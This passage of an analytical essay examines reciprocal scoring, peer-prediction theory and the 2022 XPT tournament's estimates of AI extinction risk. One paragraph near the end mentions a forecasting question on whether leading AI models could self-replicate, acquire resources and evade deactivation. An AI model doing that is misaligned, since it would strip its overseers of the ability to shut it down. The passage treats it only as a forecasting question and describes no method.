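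In the model, a larger prize also leads forecasters to put in more effort. An honest forecaster's evidence has an average squared error of 1/*e* against either the truth or the average forecast, so expected utility is −(α + π)/*e* − *C*(*e*). A larger π therefore makes precise evidence more valuable. If *C*(*e*) is linear, quadrupling α + π doubles the effort. This incentive is the method's main attraction for long-run questions, where the organiser cannot observe θ and has no other measure of accuracy to reward.

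All of this depends on forecasters having no shared starting point. On AI extinction they have several, because anyone can look up the XPT medians or the Metaculus estimate.

### What a published number does to the answers

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) analysed a closely related game. The one important addition is a public signal, which every player sees and knows the others see. Morris and Shin had in mind central banks, whose announcements can move markets by more than their accuracy warrants.

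The public figure has precision *P* (one divided by its variance), each forecaster's private evidence has precision *Q*, and matching others has weight *r*, which is π/(α + π) in the notation of the 2021 model. A forecaster who cares only about the truth gives private evidence a weight of *Q*/(*P* + *Q*). But the public figure is both evidence about the truth and a guide to what everyone else will say.

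To find the equilibrium, let everyone else put weight *K* on their private evidence and 1 − *K* on the public figure. The forecaster's best response then puts a weight of *Q*(1 − *r* + *rK*)/(*P* + *Q*) on private evidence. In equilibrium everyone does the same, so this must equal *K*. Solving for *K* gives

weight on private evidence = *Q*(1 − *r*) / [*P* + *Q*(1 − *r*)]

When the public figure and the private evidence are equally precise, the weight on the private evidence falls from 0.5 at *r* = 0 to about 0.09 at *r* = 0.9. The table applies this weighting to two forecasters. One has private evidence pointing to 10% and sees a public figure of 1%, while the other has private evidence pointing to 1% and sees a public figure of 10%. The averages use the logarithm of the odds because the probabilities are small.

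| Weight on matching others (*r*) | Weight on private evidence | Report if private is 10%, public is 1% | Report if private is 1%, public is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.8% |

Both forecasters believe the extinction risk is 3.2%. At *r* = 0.9, one reports 1.2% and the other 8.2%, only because the public figure was different for each. Reciprocal scoring therefore pushes extinction estimates toward whatever figure people publicly expect, high or low, whereas a survival-contingent payment pushes them down.

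The model also implies that forecasters will appear to agree more than they do. Their forecasts differ because their private evidence differs, so when the weight on that evidence falls from 0.5 to 0.09, the spread of forecasts shrinks by more than four-fifths. Adding forecasters does not remove errors in the public figure. In a large crowd that reports honestly, half of any such error remains in the average forecast, and at *r* = 0.9 about 91% remains. As Morris and Shin emphasise, this can happen without anyone being foolish or gullible, since each player is responding sensibly to the prize.

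### Why matching elicits common knowledge

Waggoner and Chen studied the case in which players care only about the prize. In an *output agreement* mechanism, two people answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. They proved that there is always an equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer according to their *common knowledge*, which includes only what both players know, know that the other knows, know that the other knows they know, and so on. This result fits Morris and Shin's formula, in which the weight on private evidence falls to zero as *r* approaches 1.

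An example from their paper shows how much information this can lose. There are three possible states of the world. The right answer is "star" in state 1 (40% likely) and "triangle" in states 2 (35%) and 3 (25%). One player learns only whether the state is 1, and the other learns only whether it is 3. In state 3, both players therefore know that the answer is "triangle". But the first player cannot rule out state 2, in which the second player would think "star" slightly more likely. If the two win a prize for naming the same shape, reasoning about each other can lead both to say "star" even in state 3, when both know it is wrong.

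Asking for a probability gives a less perverse result. Waggoner and Chen proved that when players report an average and lose money according to the squared distance between their reports, repeated reasoning about each other leads them to the common-knowledge answer. (A probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.) In the example, both players would end up giving "triangle" a probability of 60%, the figure they started with, which is still a poor answer because each of them is certain.

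No other payment scheme is guaranteed to do better. Waggoner and Chen proved that without a way to check answers, and without assumptions about what the players know, no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium in which players' answers draw on more than common knowledge. Nearly all such mechanisms also have equilibria in which players ignore all their information. Some alternatives, such as Bayesian truth serum, do rely on assumptions about what players know, and can elicit private information when those assumptions hold.

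*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the condition under which even simple matching can encourage truthful answers to a question with two possible signals, high and low. Whichever signal a player sees, the other player must be more likely than not to have seen the same one. This condition is hard to meet when few people are alarmed. If one person in ten finds the case for AI extinction convincing, being convinced might reasonably raise someone's estimate that their partner is convinced from 10% to 30%, but they would still be more likely to match by answering "not convinced".

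### Four worries, and whether the replies work for AI extinction

Karger and colleagues anticipated four ways forecasters might depart from the honest equilibrium and proposed a remedy for each. The remedies are reasonable for pandemic policy, but most are weaker for questions about extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster might expect the panel to be biased and copy that bias. The proposed remedy is a panel of superforecasters, who have been well calibrated on a wide range of questions. But those questions resolved quickly, and whether superforecasters underestimate the risk from AI is what the two sides dispute. An AI expert who believes the risk is 10% must think the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is too low. If that expert is paid to match them, the expert has a reason to answer below 10%, however good the superforecasters' record is on questions such as elections.

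In the 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues wrote that "the unknowability of priors is critical", because the method assumes that forecasters cannot guess the other side's opinions. They gave the example of someone who expects a panel of China hawks to be obsessed with biological war and copies that obsession instead of analyzing the question. Opinions about AI are just as easy to guess once a forecaster knows who is on the panel.

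The second worry is that forecasters may ignore private information. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has no reason to use it if the other team has not seen it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

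By this calculation, somebody on the panel will probably find the article, but the forecaster is trying to predict the panel's median. On average, five of the 50 would find it, and the median will hardly move unless those five persuade their colleagues. The chances are also not independent, since a whole team may lack anyone who reads the language. The XPT's inconclusive debates suggest that disagreements about AI extinction seldom come from an undiscovered article. An expert predicting superforecasters' answers should leave out any argument that the superforecasters have already heard and rejected.

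Laziness is the problem that Karger and colleagues can best address without knowing the outcome. They suggest choosing people who value their reputation for rigour, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having judges rate written rationales for creativity, logic and factual accuracy. Organisers can do all of this for extinction questions too. It is less clear how forecasters will use the extra effort. In the 2021 model, effort gives them independent evidence about the world. But Hellwig and Veldkamp's *Knowing What Others Know* found that when people want to coordinate their actions, they also want to coordinate the information they acquire. A diligent forecaster might then put the extra effort into reading the same reports as everyone else.

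Finally, friends on different teams might agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues recommend anonymous teams, monitoring, and scoring against several teams or randomly chosen individuals. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* doubted that this would stop a dedicated cheater, but noted that people can in theory cheat in any tournament and that most tournaments manage anyway. Extinction questions are no more vulnerable than others to this kind of collusion. But forecasters who all know the same published estimate can coordinate on it without communicating, and anonymity doesn't prevent that.

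### The experiment with checkable questions

Karger and colleagues ran an experiment in June 2021 to test whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate. They recruited people through the survey site Prolific and excluded those who failed attention checks, rushed the survey or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284. Participants answered ten questions about what would happen on 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each question, they gave a median and four other percentiles.

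The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. One group competed for $100 prizes based on Brier-style accuracy, and another for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control condition, a lottery decided the winners, so accuracy earned nothing. The errors below are standardised so that the control group's mean is zero, and lower numbers are better.

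| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring (*p* = 0.40) and clearly better than no scoring. On the secondary measure, which uses all five percentiles, it did slightly worse than Brier scoring (*p* = 0.03). So people told to match experts seem to try about as hard as people told to be right, and they lose little or no accuracy on short-run questions.

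The experiment is a much weaker test of whether matching distorts forecasts. The researchers gave everyone a link to historical data for each question and suggested five minutes of research, so most of what participants knew was public. Morris and Shin's model predicts no distortion when all the information is public, because forecasters have no private evidence to suppress. The instructions also told the reciprocal group that the best way to match superforecasters was to be as accurate as possible.

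The reciprocal group seems to have taken that advice, or at least not to have found a better way of matching. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median forecast was closer to the superforecasters' median than the reciprocal group's, though often by very little. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, compared with about 122,000 for the reciprocal group, 118,000 for the Brier group and 117,000 for the control group. Unlike people forecasting AI extinction, the participants had no published superforecaster estimates to copy.

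The panel's 17 superforecasters also had a direct reason to be right, which made them a good target. According to the paper's main text, they competed for prizes based on their own accuracy, on questions that resolved within the month. (The instructions instead told the reciprocal group that the superforecasters' scores would depend on matching one another. Participants never saw the panel's forecasts, so only their beliefs about the panel could have affected their answers.) No panel forecasting extinction can be rewarded for accuracy in this way. An organiser would have to pay it for matching a second panel, and the second for matching a third, and nobody's pay would depend on whether humanity goes extinct, however many panels the organiser added.

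### The forecasts of COVID-19 policies

In the second study, Karger and colleagues used the method on their uncheckable questions about COVID-19 policies. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating US deaths, first with no change in policy and then under each of the 13 policies, two of which combined several measures. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between their estimates and the other team's median.

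The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020 (1 means identical rankings). Agreement was weaker on the more extreme scenarios, at 0.60 for the 25th percentile and 0.74 for the 75th. Both teams' forecasts favoured combining a mask mandate, mask production and a three-week stay-at-home order, which the combined group expected to prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent almost no deaths that year.

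Karger and colleagues interpreted the teams' agreement as a sign that the forecasts were stable, and compared the rankings with later studies. Those studies also found relatively little benefit from contact tracing and from banning only large gatherings. They found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than the forecasters' ranking implied, although the forecasters were considering a stricter order than most US states imposed. Astral Codex Ten described the ranking as looking basically reasonable, but added that a close match with the leading scientific paper would not have been very impressive, since forecasters might have found that paper and reported its results. Two teams that never spoke could also have agreed because both used the same paper.

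One part of the study could be checked against real outcomes, and there the forecasters were too optimistic. Assuming no change in policy, their median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The US reported just under 379,000 in 2020, and about 317,000 in 2021 by the end of September. The median forecaster had given only a 5% chance that deaths would exceed 300,000 in the whole of 2021. Skilled forecasters who were paid to match one another were clearly wrong together, though it would be unfair to blame the scoring, since other projections from around that time were similar for 2020. Karger and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

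After the tournament, 19 of the experienced forecasters who took part completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven, more than a third, said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by an average of about 15%, so the distortion seems to have been modest. As Keynes would have predicted, the most common reason for doing so, which seven people chose, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other group might be biased, and three thought they had information the other group lacked.

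### Does skill at predicting others go with accuracy?

Organisers can also use reciprocal scores to identify good forecasters, even if they don't fully trust the forecasts. It takes around 100 resolved questions to distinguish skill from luck, according to Telling the Future, a newsletter by a participant in Tetlock's original forecasting programme. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews ways to find skilled forecasters sooner. One of the five kinds it lists is *intersubjective* measures, which compare a person's forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of with outcomes.

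The evidence from questions that resolve is encouraging. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports an experiment where everyone predicted the same events at the same times, so nobody gained an advantage by forecasting late or choosing easy questions. Scores based on similarity to other forecasters were available immediately and were valid and reliable measures of talent. Asking people directly what they expected others to believe also worked. The newsletter describes such scores as almost as effective as scores based on actual results.

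Scoring forecasters against other people's forecasts may sometimes be better than scoring them against outcomes. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* argues that an average forecast can be a less noisy standard than a single outcome. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% is better than one who says 50%, but three times in ten the event doesn't happen and the worse forecaster gets the better score. If both are scored against a crowd average of 68%, the better forecaster always gets the better score. The preprint shows this advantage in simulations, and also finds that intersubjective measures work in a study of 894 people who gave their own forecasts and predicted other people's.

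If the crowd in that example said 45%, the worse forecaster would win every time, and more questions of the same kind would only make the result look more certain. Skill at predicting others therefore correlates with accuracy partly because crowds tend to be roughly right about the short-run questions in these studies. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) builds on this correlation, proposing to use people's skill at predicting others' predictions to improve both group and individual judgments. Applying this to extinction requires assuming that the people who best understand what others think about extinction also know the most about extinction itself, but someone could become very good at predicting others' views just by following the debate closely.

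Karger and colleagues suggested in 2022 that organisers should pair the two tasks, a practice they called *shadowing*. Forecasters give their own forecast on a long-run question and separately predict what the other team will say. This removes most of the pressure described by Morris and Shin, because an expert who believes 10% can say so and still win the prize by predicting that superforecasters will say 0.4%. The organiser can also score the prediction with a proper scoring rule, since the other team's answer is available within days. Karger and colleagues hoped this quick feedback would make people more careful than if they had to wait ten or twenty years for a result. But if the prize depends only on the prediction, forecasters earn nothing for an accurate forecast of their own, and the organiser again relies on them to work hard and answer honestly without a reward.

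## How the 2022 tournament scored its long-run questions, and who scored well

On questions about the distant future, the XPT's organisers asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what other participants would say, much as Karger and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. Participants earned money only for their predictions about others, so the headline medians for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, come from their own, unpaid forecasts.

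### What the organisers paid for

In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, FRI's research director, described how the tournament paid forecasters. For short-run questions, the organisers put part of their grant in escrow and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule. This would not work for questions about 2100, since few people care about winning $10 that far in the future. For the long-run questions about existential risk, the organisers therefore rewarded people for predicting what superforecasters and experts in the relevant field would say.

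| What the participant wrote | What the organisers compared it with | Did accuracy earn money? |
|---|---|---|
| Own forecast, for dates up to 2030 | What happened | Yes, in 2024 or 2030 |
| Own forecast, for later dates | Nothing | No |
| Prediction of superforecasters' answers, for later dates | Superforecasters' own forecasts | Yes |
| Prediction of experts' answers, for later dates | Experts' own forecasts | Yes |

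The organisers advertised total pay of $2,000 to $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy. They asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Someone who worked the minimum hours for the minimum pay would have earned about $42 to $56 an hour.

The question about AI extinction by 2030 falls within the 2030 cut-off, so the organisers score it on the outcome and can pay for it only if humanity survives. This gives forecasters a minuscule incentive to report low probabilities. Suppose the organisers put $1,000 on this question alone and used a Brier rule. If humanity survived, someone who wrote 0.0001%, the superforecasters' median, would receive less than a hundredth of a cent more than someone who wrote 0.02%, the experts' median.

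The superforecasters' 0.38% was an unpaid forecast, though FRI's own publications can give the impression that the long-run forecasts earned money. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants' own long-run forecasts were "unincentivised", and that FRI's report mainly uses those. The summary by Hadshar and FRI, however, describes the long-run forecasts as "incentivized" and calls them the first incentivised public forecasts of AI extinction risk from superforecasters. The two descriptions are compatible if "incentivized" refers to the whole exercise, in which participants made a paid prediction alongside each unpaid forecast.

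Participants had no financial reason to distort their own forecasts for 2100 or to work on them, just as if they had been paid a flat fee. In Karger's 2021 experiment, people with no incentive to be accurate did worse than the rest. But XPT participants were much more committed than people from a survey site, and they could also win rewards for persuading others, so their unpaid forecasts were probably more careful than the experiment suggests.

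The unpaid forecasts also served as the targets for the paid predictions. The XPT therefore differs from pure reciprocal scoring, where each person's paid answer is someone else's target and everyone has to predict other people's predictions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) similarly describes the 2021 experiment, whose participants predicted the answers of superforecasters recruited separately by the researchers, as closer to "proxy scoring", in which an organiser grades people against a stand-in for the truth. In the XPT, the stand-in was what other participants said they believed. A participant who wanted the prize had to work out what superforecasters think about AI, but not what they expect other people to think.

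### Could the paid answers have influenced the unpaid ones?

A person who has just predicted that AI experts will say 3% may feel uneasy about giving 0.01% as their own forecast. If participants moved their forecasts toward what they expected from the other group, superforecasters would have gone up and experts down, and the true gap would be larger than FRI measured. If they moved toward what they expected from their own group, each group would appear to agree more than it did, but the medians would stay about the same. Neither kind of influence seems likely to have produced an eightfold gap.

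Some movement of this sort would be reasonable, because a forecaster who respects superforecasters and realises that most of them will say less than 1% should take that into account. The organisers could not tell from the forecasts alone whether people moved for this reason or out of mere discomfort. They could partly check by asking a random half of participants only for their own forecasts. If the two halves gave the same answers, the prediction task would have had no influence of either kind.

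Participants could also cheat, because each person's own forecast helps determine the median that others, and perhaps that person, are trying to predict. A superforecaster who predicted 0.5% for the group could also give 0.5% as a personal forecast to bring the median closer. With 88 superforecasters answering, one person could shift the median only to a neighbouring answer, which may well be the same round number. Each of the roughly 30 AI experts had more influence, but still not much.

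A more serious problem may be how the prize for the long-run questions affected participants' use of time. It rewarded knowing other participants' opinions, so an hour reading teammates' comments could raise a participant's expected earnings more than an hour studying how an AI system might kill everyone. Participants would then have had less reason to revise their initial beliefs, and the effect on the headline numbers would depend on what those beliefs were.

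### The best predictors gave lower estimates

FRI combined each participant's success at predicting the two groups into a reciprocal score. Within both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. Hadshar and FRI give these medians for AI by 2100:

| Group | Number of people | AI extinction | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 2.13% |
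| Top fifth of superforecasters | 16 | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| All AI experts | 29 or 30 | 3% | 12% |
| Top fifth of AI experts | 5 | 0.24% | 3% |

The top superforecasters' median for extinction is less than a quarter of their group's, and the top experts' median is less than a twelfth of theirs. Overall, the experts' median is almost eight times the superforecasters', but among the top fifths it is under three times. The same table in Hadshar's summary shows no such narrowing for AI extinction by 2050, where the experts' median is about 37 times the superforecasters' overall and 40 times among the top fifths. The narrower gap for extinction is therefore weak evidence that the experts and superforecasters who understand each other best mostly agree.

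The pattern extends beyond AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper on whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, reports FRI's results for extinction from any cause by 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability at 0.4% and the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts from all fields, the top fifth put it at 1.1% and the bottom fifth at 32%.

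The 0.24% for AI experts is the least reliable of these numbers because it is the median of only five answers, which makes it one person's forecast. If a quarter of all the AI experts gave 0.24% or less, five experts picked at random would have a median that low about one time in ten. The top experts' low forecasts for catastrophe add little support, because the same five people gave both sets of answers. The all-cause comparison is more reliable because a fifth of the 80 experts is 16 people and the difference between the top and bottom fifths is very large.

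Outside reviewers also criticised the statistics in FRI's full report. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). *Deep Analysis*, an unverified, AI-written comparison of these reviews with the later journal article, lists their main criticisms. According to this list, the reviewers thought that the report's confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, and that FRI should have done more statistical inference and measured how far answers depended on one another. They also criticised FRI's methods for combining forecasts, asked whether it had dealt adequately with dropout, and noted that participants had received little training.

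The organisers showed participants some earlier published forecasts, and the reviewers asked whether these had anchored people's answers. If so, they probably anchored both people's own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts. Someone who stuck close to the displayed numbers would then agree with everyone else who did so, and could get a good reciprocal score without any insight into the other participants.

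### Are high scorers better forecasters?

If people who predict others well also predict events well, the low estimates of the top fifths deserve extra weight. FRI and Hadshar call it plausible that people with better reciprocal scores are generally more accurate. They add that the method is too new to establish this for long-range forecasts, and that nobody will know for decades which forecasts were better, so readers should use their own judgment. The short-run studies described earlier are encouraging, but the crowd in them was usually about right.

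*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives a reason to take the high scorers seriously even without such studies. People who can predict what others will say plausibly understand opposing arguments best, and the high scorers gave low estimates. An expert who can explain exactly why colleagues are worried but doesn't share their worry may be more credible than one who has never encountered the argument.

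Participants could predict someone's forecast without understanding the reasons for it. As Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris, participants made their first forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers put superforecasters and experts on the same teams, and in the fourth they asked each team to look at other teams' forecasts. To the extent that predictions from these later stages counted, a participant could score well by paying attention to the forecasts posted online. That takes diligence, which probably helps with forecasting too, but it is very different from knowing whether AI will cause human extinction.

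The tournament's resolved questions partly test whether the high scorers gave low estimates of extinction risk because they were better forecasters. If so, people with good short-run records should also have given low estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between these estimates and accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve. Many of those questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which ought to favour people who expect little to change. If those people also gave low estimates of extinction risk, the lack of a correlation is more surprising.

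This is limited evidence, because FRI could easily have missed a weak correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates. Suppose reciprocal scores correlate at 0.3 with short-run accuracy and at −0.4 with long-run risk estimates, and that skill is the only thing connecting all three. The correlation between short-run accuracy and risk estimates could then be as weak as −0.12. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

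Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts, but they were less accurate on the four questions about AI progress that have since resolved. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with superforecasters giving it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. A person can underestimate the speed of AI progress and still be right that AI won't cause extinction. But these are the closest questions to the disputed one that can be checked, and on them skill at predicting superforecasters did not indicate accuracy.

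### Superforecasters know superforecasters

Hadshar and FRI point out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may come from knowing their colleagues.

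Experts, though, did not have the same advantage in predicting other experts, which they should have had if acquaintance explained everything. One possible reason is that the experts were not a community in the way superforecasters were. On an AI question, they had to predict the answers of the AI specialists, and most of the 80 experts specialised in something else. A nuclear-weapons researcher may know no more about the opinions of machine-learning researchers than a superforecaster does. Another possible reason is that superforecasters are good at working out what strangers believe, and that this made up for their distance from the field. The second explanation would give some support to the idea that reciprocal scores measure a useful skill.

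Acquaintance explains the difference between the groups better than it explains the pattern inside them. It doesn't explain why the superforecasters who predicted others best were less worried than the rest. Perhaps the people at the centre of the community are typical of it and the worried ones are newer or more isolated, but nothing in the published results shows this. Acquaintance more easily explains the pattern among experts. Since the score depends partly on predicting superforecasters, an expert who has superforecaster friends, or simply thinks like a superforecaster, should do well and would probably also give a low estimate. In every AI comparison FRI published, the top experts' median was closer to that of superforecasters as a whole than to that of their fellow AI experts.

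FRI could test this by scoring experts' predictions of other experts separately from their predictions of superforecasters. If the experts who best predicted other experts also gave low estimates, familiarity with superforecasters would not explain the pattern. If only those who best predicted superforecasters gave low estimates, there would be little reason to think that high-scoring experts knew anything special about AI.

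### People who assume that others agree with them

People often expect others to share their opinions, and when they do, their reciprocal scores depend on how typical those opinions are. The table below shows four hypothetical forecasters who each predict that both groups' medians will match the forecaster's own estimate. The real medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. Errors are squared distances in percentage points, as in the 2021 version of reciprocal scoring, except in the last column, which uses squared distances between the logarithms of the probabilities. Lower errors are better.

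| Forecaster | Own belief, and prediction for both groups | Error for superforecasters | Error for experts | Total error | Total error on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.1% | 0.08 | 8.41 | 8.49 | 13.4 |
| Emil | 1% | 0.38 | 4.00 | 4.38 | 2.1 |
| Faye | 10% | 92.5 | 49.0 | 141.5 | 12.1 |
| Gus | 30% | 877.3 | 729.0 | 1,606.3 | 24.4 |

Emil scores best on either scale because his belief happens to fall between the two medians, although he made no effort to understand anyone. The others could improve their scores by moving their answers partway toward the crowd's. But if all four moved by the same proportion, their errors would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would not change.

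Dora's score is a little worse than Emil's and much better than Faye's, because an estimate cannot go below zero but can go far above the median. Someone who predicted 0% for both groups would have a total error of 9.14 and beat anyone who predicted more than 3.38% for both. The logarithmic scale does not limit how far an estimate can fall below the median, and on it Faye scores slightly better than Dora. So people with low estimates could appear more skilled partly because of how the organiser measures distance.

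Adding more questions would not correct the problem. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants who thought one risk was high tended to think the others were high too. A pessimist who assumes other participants share their views will therefore overestimate the crowd's forecasts on AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The resulting scores will be consistently poor, which could easily be mistaken for a consistent lack of skill.

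Forecasters can reasonably project their own views onto others. In the 2021 model they should, because their own evidence is the best guide they have to what everyone else will say. But if they all do this, the reciprocal score measures only how close each forecaster is to the crowd.

There is direct evidence that some XPT participants projected their own views onto others. Karger and colleagues report in their journal article on the tournament that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range AI-risk forecasts. Projection would also explain the high estimates at the bottom of the rankings. The bottom fifth of experts put extinction from all causes at 32%, when the medians they were trying to predict were probably close to 1% and 6%. People with such extreme views would score badly if they shifted their predictions even slightly toward their own opinion.

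The explanation does much less well for the top scorers. If everyone projects equally, the best scores should go to people like Emil, whose beliefs are between 0.38% and 3%. The actual top fifths had medians of 0.088% and 0.24%, which are below both targets. The explanation still does poorly if only predictions about superforecasters count. Suppose about two-thirds of superforecasters were within a factor of ten of their median, with their estimates spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale. The fifth of them nearest to 0.38% in percentage points would then have a median of about 0.33%, nearly four times the 0.088% that FRI found.

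A one-sided version of projection fits better, in which people with estimates above their group's median assume that others agree with them, while people below it do not. The accurate predictors would then all come from the lower half, so a typical member of the top fifth would be around the 25th percentile. With the same assumed spread, that is about 0.08% for superforecasters, close to the actual 0.088%. For experts it is about 0.6%, well above the actual 0.24%, though the actual figure comes from only five people. Because the spread is an assumption, the close match for superforecasters shows only that the explanation could work.

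Projection might have been one-sided in 2022, plausibly because anyone could look up what worried people thought. Hadshar and FRI list several published estimates, including 5% for extinction by 2070 from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and 10% for a broader kind of existential catastrophe by 2120 from the philosopher Toby Ord. Very low published estimates were rarer, and according to Karger nobody had asked superforecasters before. A sceptic therefore had good information about how the other side would answer. A worried expert guessing the superforecasters' median had little to go on except their own view and the views of people they knew.

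On this account, the top fifths gave low estimates because sceptics had better information about their opponents' numbers, which is not evidence that they had better information about AI. The published results do not rule out greater skill as the explanation. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether participants with very low estimates underestimated the crowd as badly as the worried participants overestimated it. If those with very low estimates predicted the crowd accurately in the first stage, before participants had seen each other's forecasts, researchers could then check whether they did equally well on questions with no published estimates to consult.

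## Reputation when no one can be shown to be wrong

XPT participants earned no money for their own forecasts about 2100, but their teammates could read those forecasts and judge the people who made them. People who want to look competent or stay on good terms with colleagues might adjust their forecasts for that reason alone. A colleague's disapproval is also immediate, while a payment due in 2100 is a weaker incentive because it is so far away.

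### Which forecasts can look foolish

The table shows how survival or extinction by 2100 would affect two people, one who gave the superforecasters' median and one who gave the experts'.

| Forecast | Outcome | What the outcome shows | Effect on reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Survival | Very slightly favours this forecast | Looks sensible |
| 0.38% | Extinction | Favours the 3% forecast by about 8 to 1 | None, because nobody is left to notice |
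| 3% | Survival | Very slightly favours the 0.38% forecast | May look alarmist |
| 3% | Extinction | Favours this forecast by about 8 to 1 | None, because nobody is left to give credit |

Only survival can affect anyone's reputation, and it always makes the lower forecast look better, though it is very weak evidence for that forecast. A 3% risk spread evenly over the years to 2100 is about 0.04% a year. After one uneventful year, someone who was undecided between the two forecasts should be about 50.01% confident in the lower one. Even survival to 2100 favours it only by a factor of 1.03. But few audiences do this arithmetic, and a person who keeps warning of a disaster that doesn't happen can easily look foolish.

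Tetlock and colleagues compare false alarms to crying wolf. They also describe the view that better forecasting of rare disasters is hopeless because it may take centuries to discover who is well calibrated, and even then there will be only one run of history to judge by. They reply that anyone who sets priorities among disasters relies on probabilities anyway, and that pretending otherwise helps demagogues. That is a good reason to ask for extinction forecasts, but it doesn't give anyone a way to check them.

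Worried forecasters also have some protection from being shown wrong, as long as their deadlines are distant. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance of extinction by 2030 and a rival gives 1%, humanity's survival to that date favours the rival by about two to one. Most people who forecast 50% by 2100 today don't face that risk, because they won't be alive then.

Sceptics could be embarrassed by events short of extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a follow-up study in which FRI brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI (25% risk by 2100) and some sceptical (0.1%). The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk to 1%. It would therefore badly surprise them but still leave their estimate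 far below the other group's.

FRI also looked for short-run questions whose answers would narrow the disagreement between the two groups. The best one would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average, by 2030, so neither side expected the next few years to prove it wrong.

### Looking competent by agreeing

In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers whose careers depend on seeming well informed sometimes ignore good private evidence and copy other managers. In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart, with useful evidence, or dumb, with evidence that is only noise, and neither knows which type they are. Employers see both decisions and, later, whether the investment paid off, then judge how likely each manager is to be smart.

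Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to see the same evidence. If the second manager contradicts the first, the market suspects that at least one of them is dumb. If they agree and the investment fails, the market can blame bad luck that would have fooled smart managers too. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, calls this sharing the blame. The second manager therefore has a reason to copy the first, even when their own evidence points the other way. Keynes had made the same observation about investors, writing that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally" (quoted by Chicago Booth).

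In a later comment on that article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that copying usually occurs even if smart managers' evidence is independent. Suppose everyone initially gives an investment a 60% chance of success, and each manager's evidence is right 70% of the time. The first manager sees good evidence and invests, which reveals that evidence to everyone. The second manager sees bad evidence. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the second manager is back at 60% and still expects success. If the investment succeeds, the market will think better of a manager who seems to have had good evidence. The second manager therefore invests too, and the market never learns about the bad evidence.

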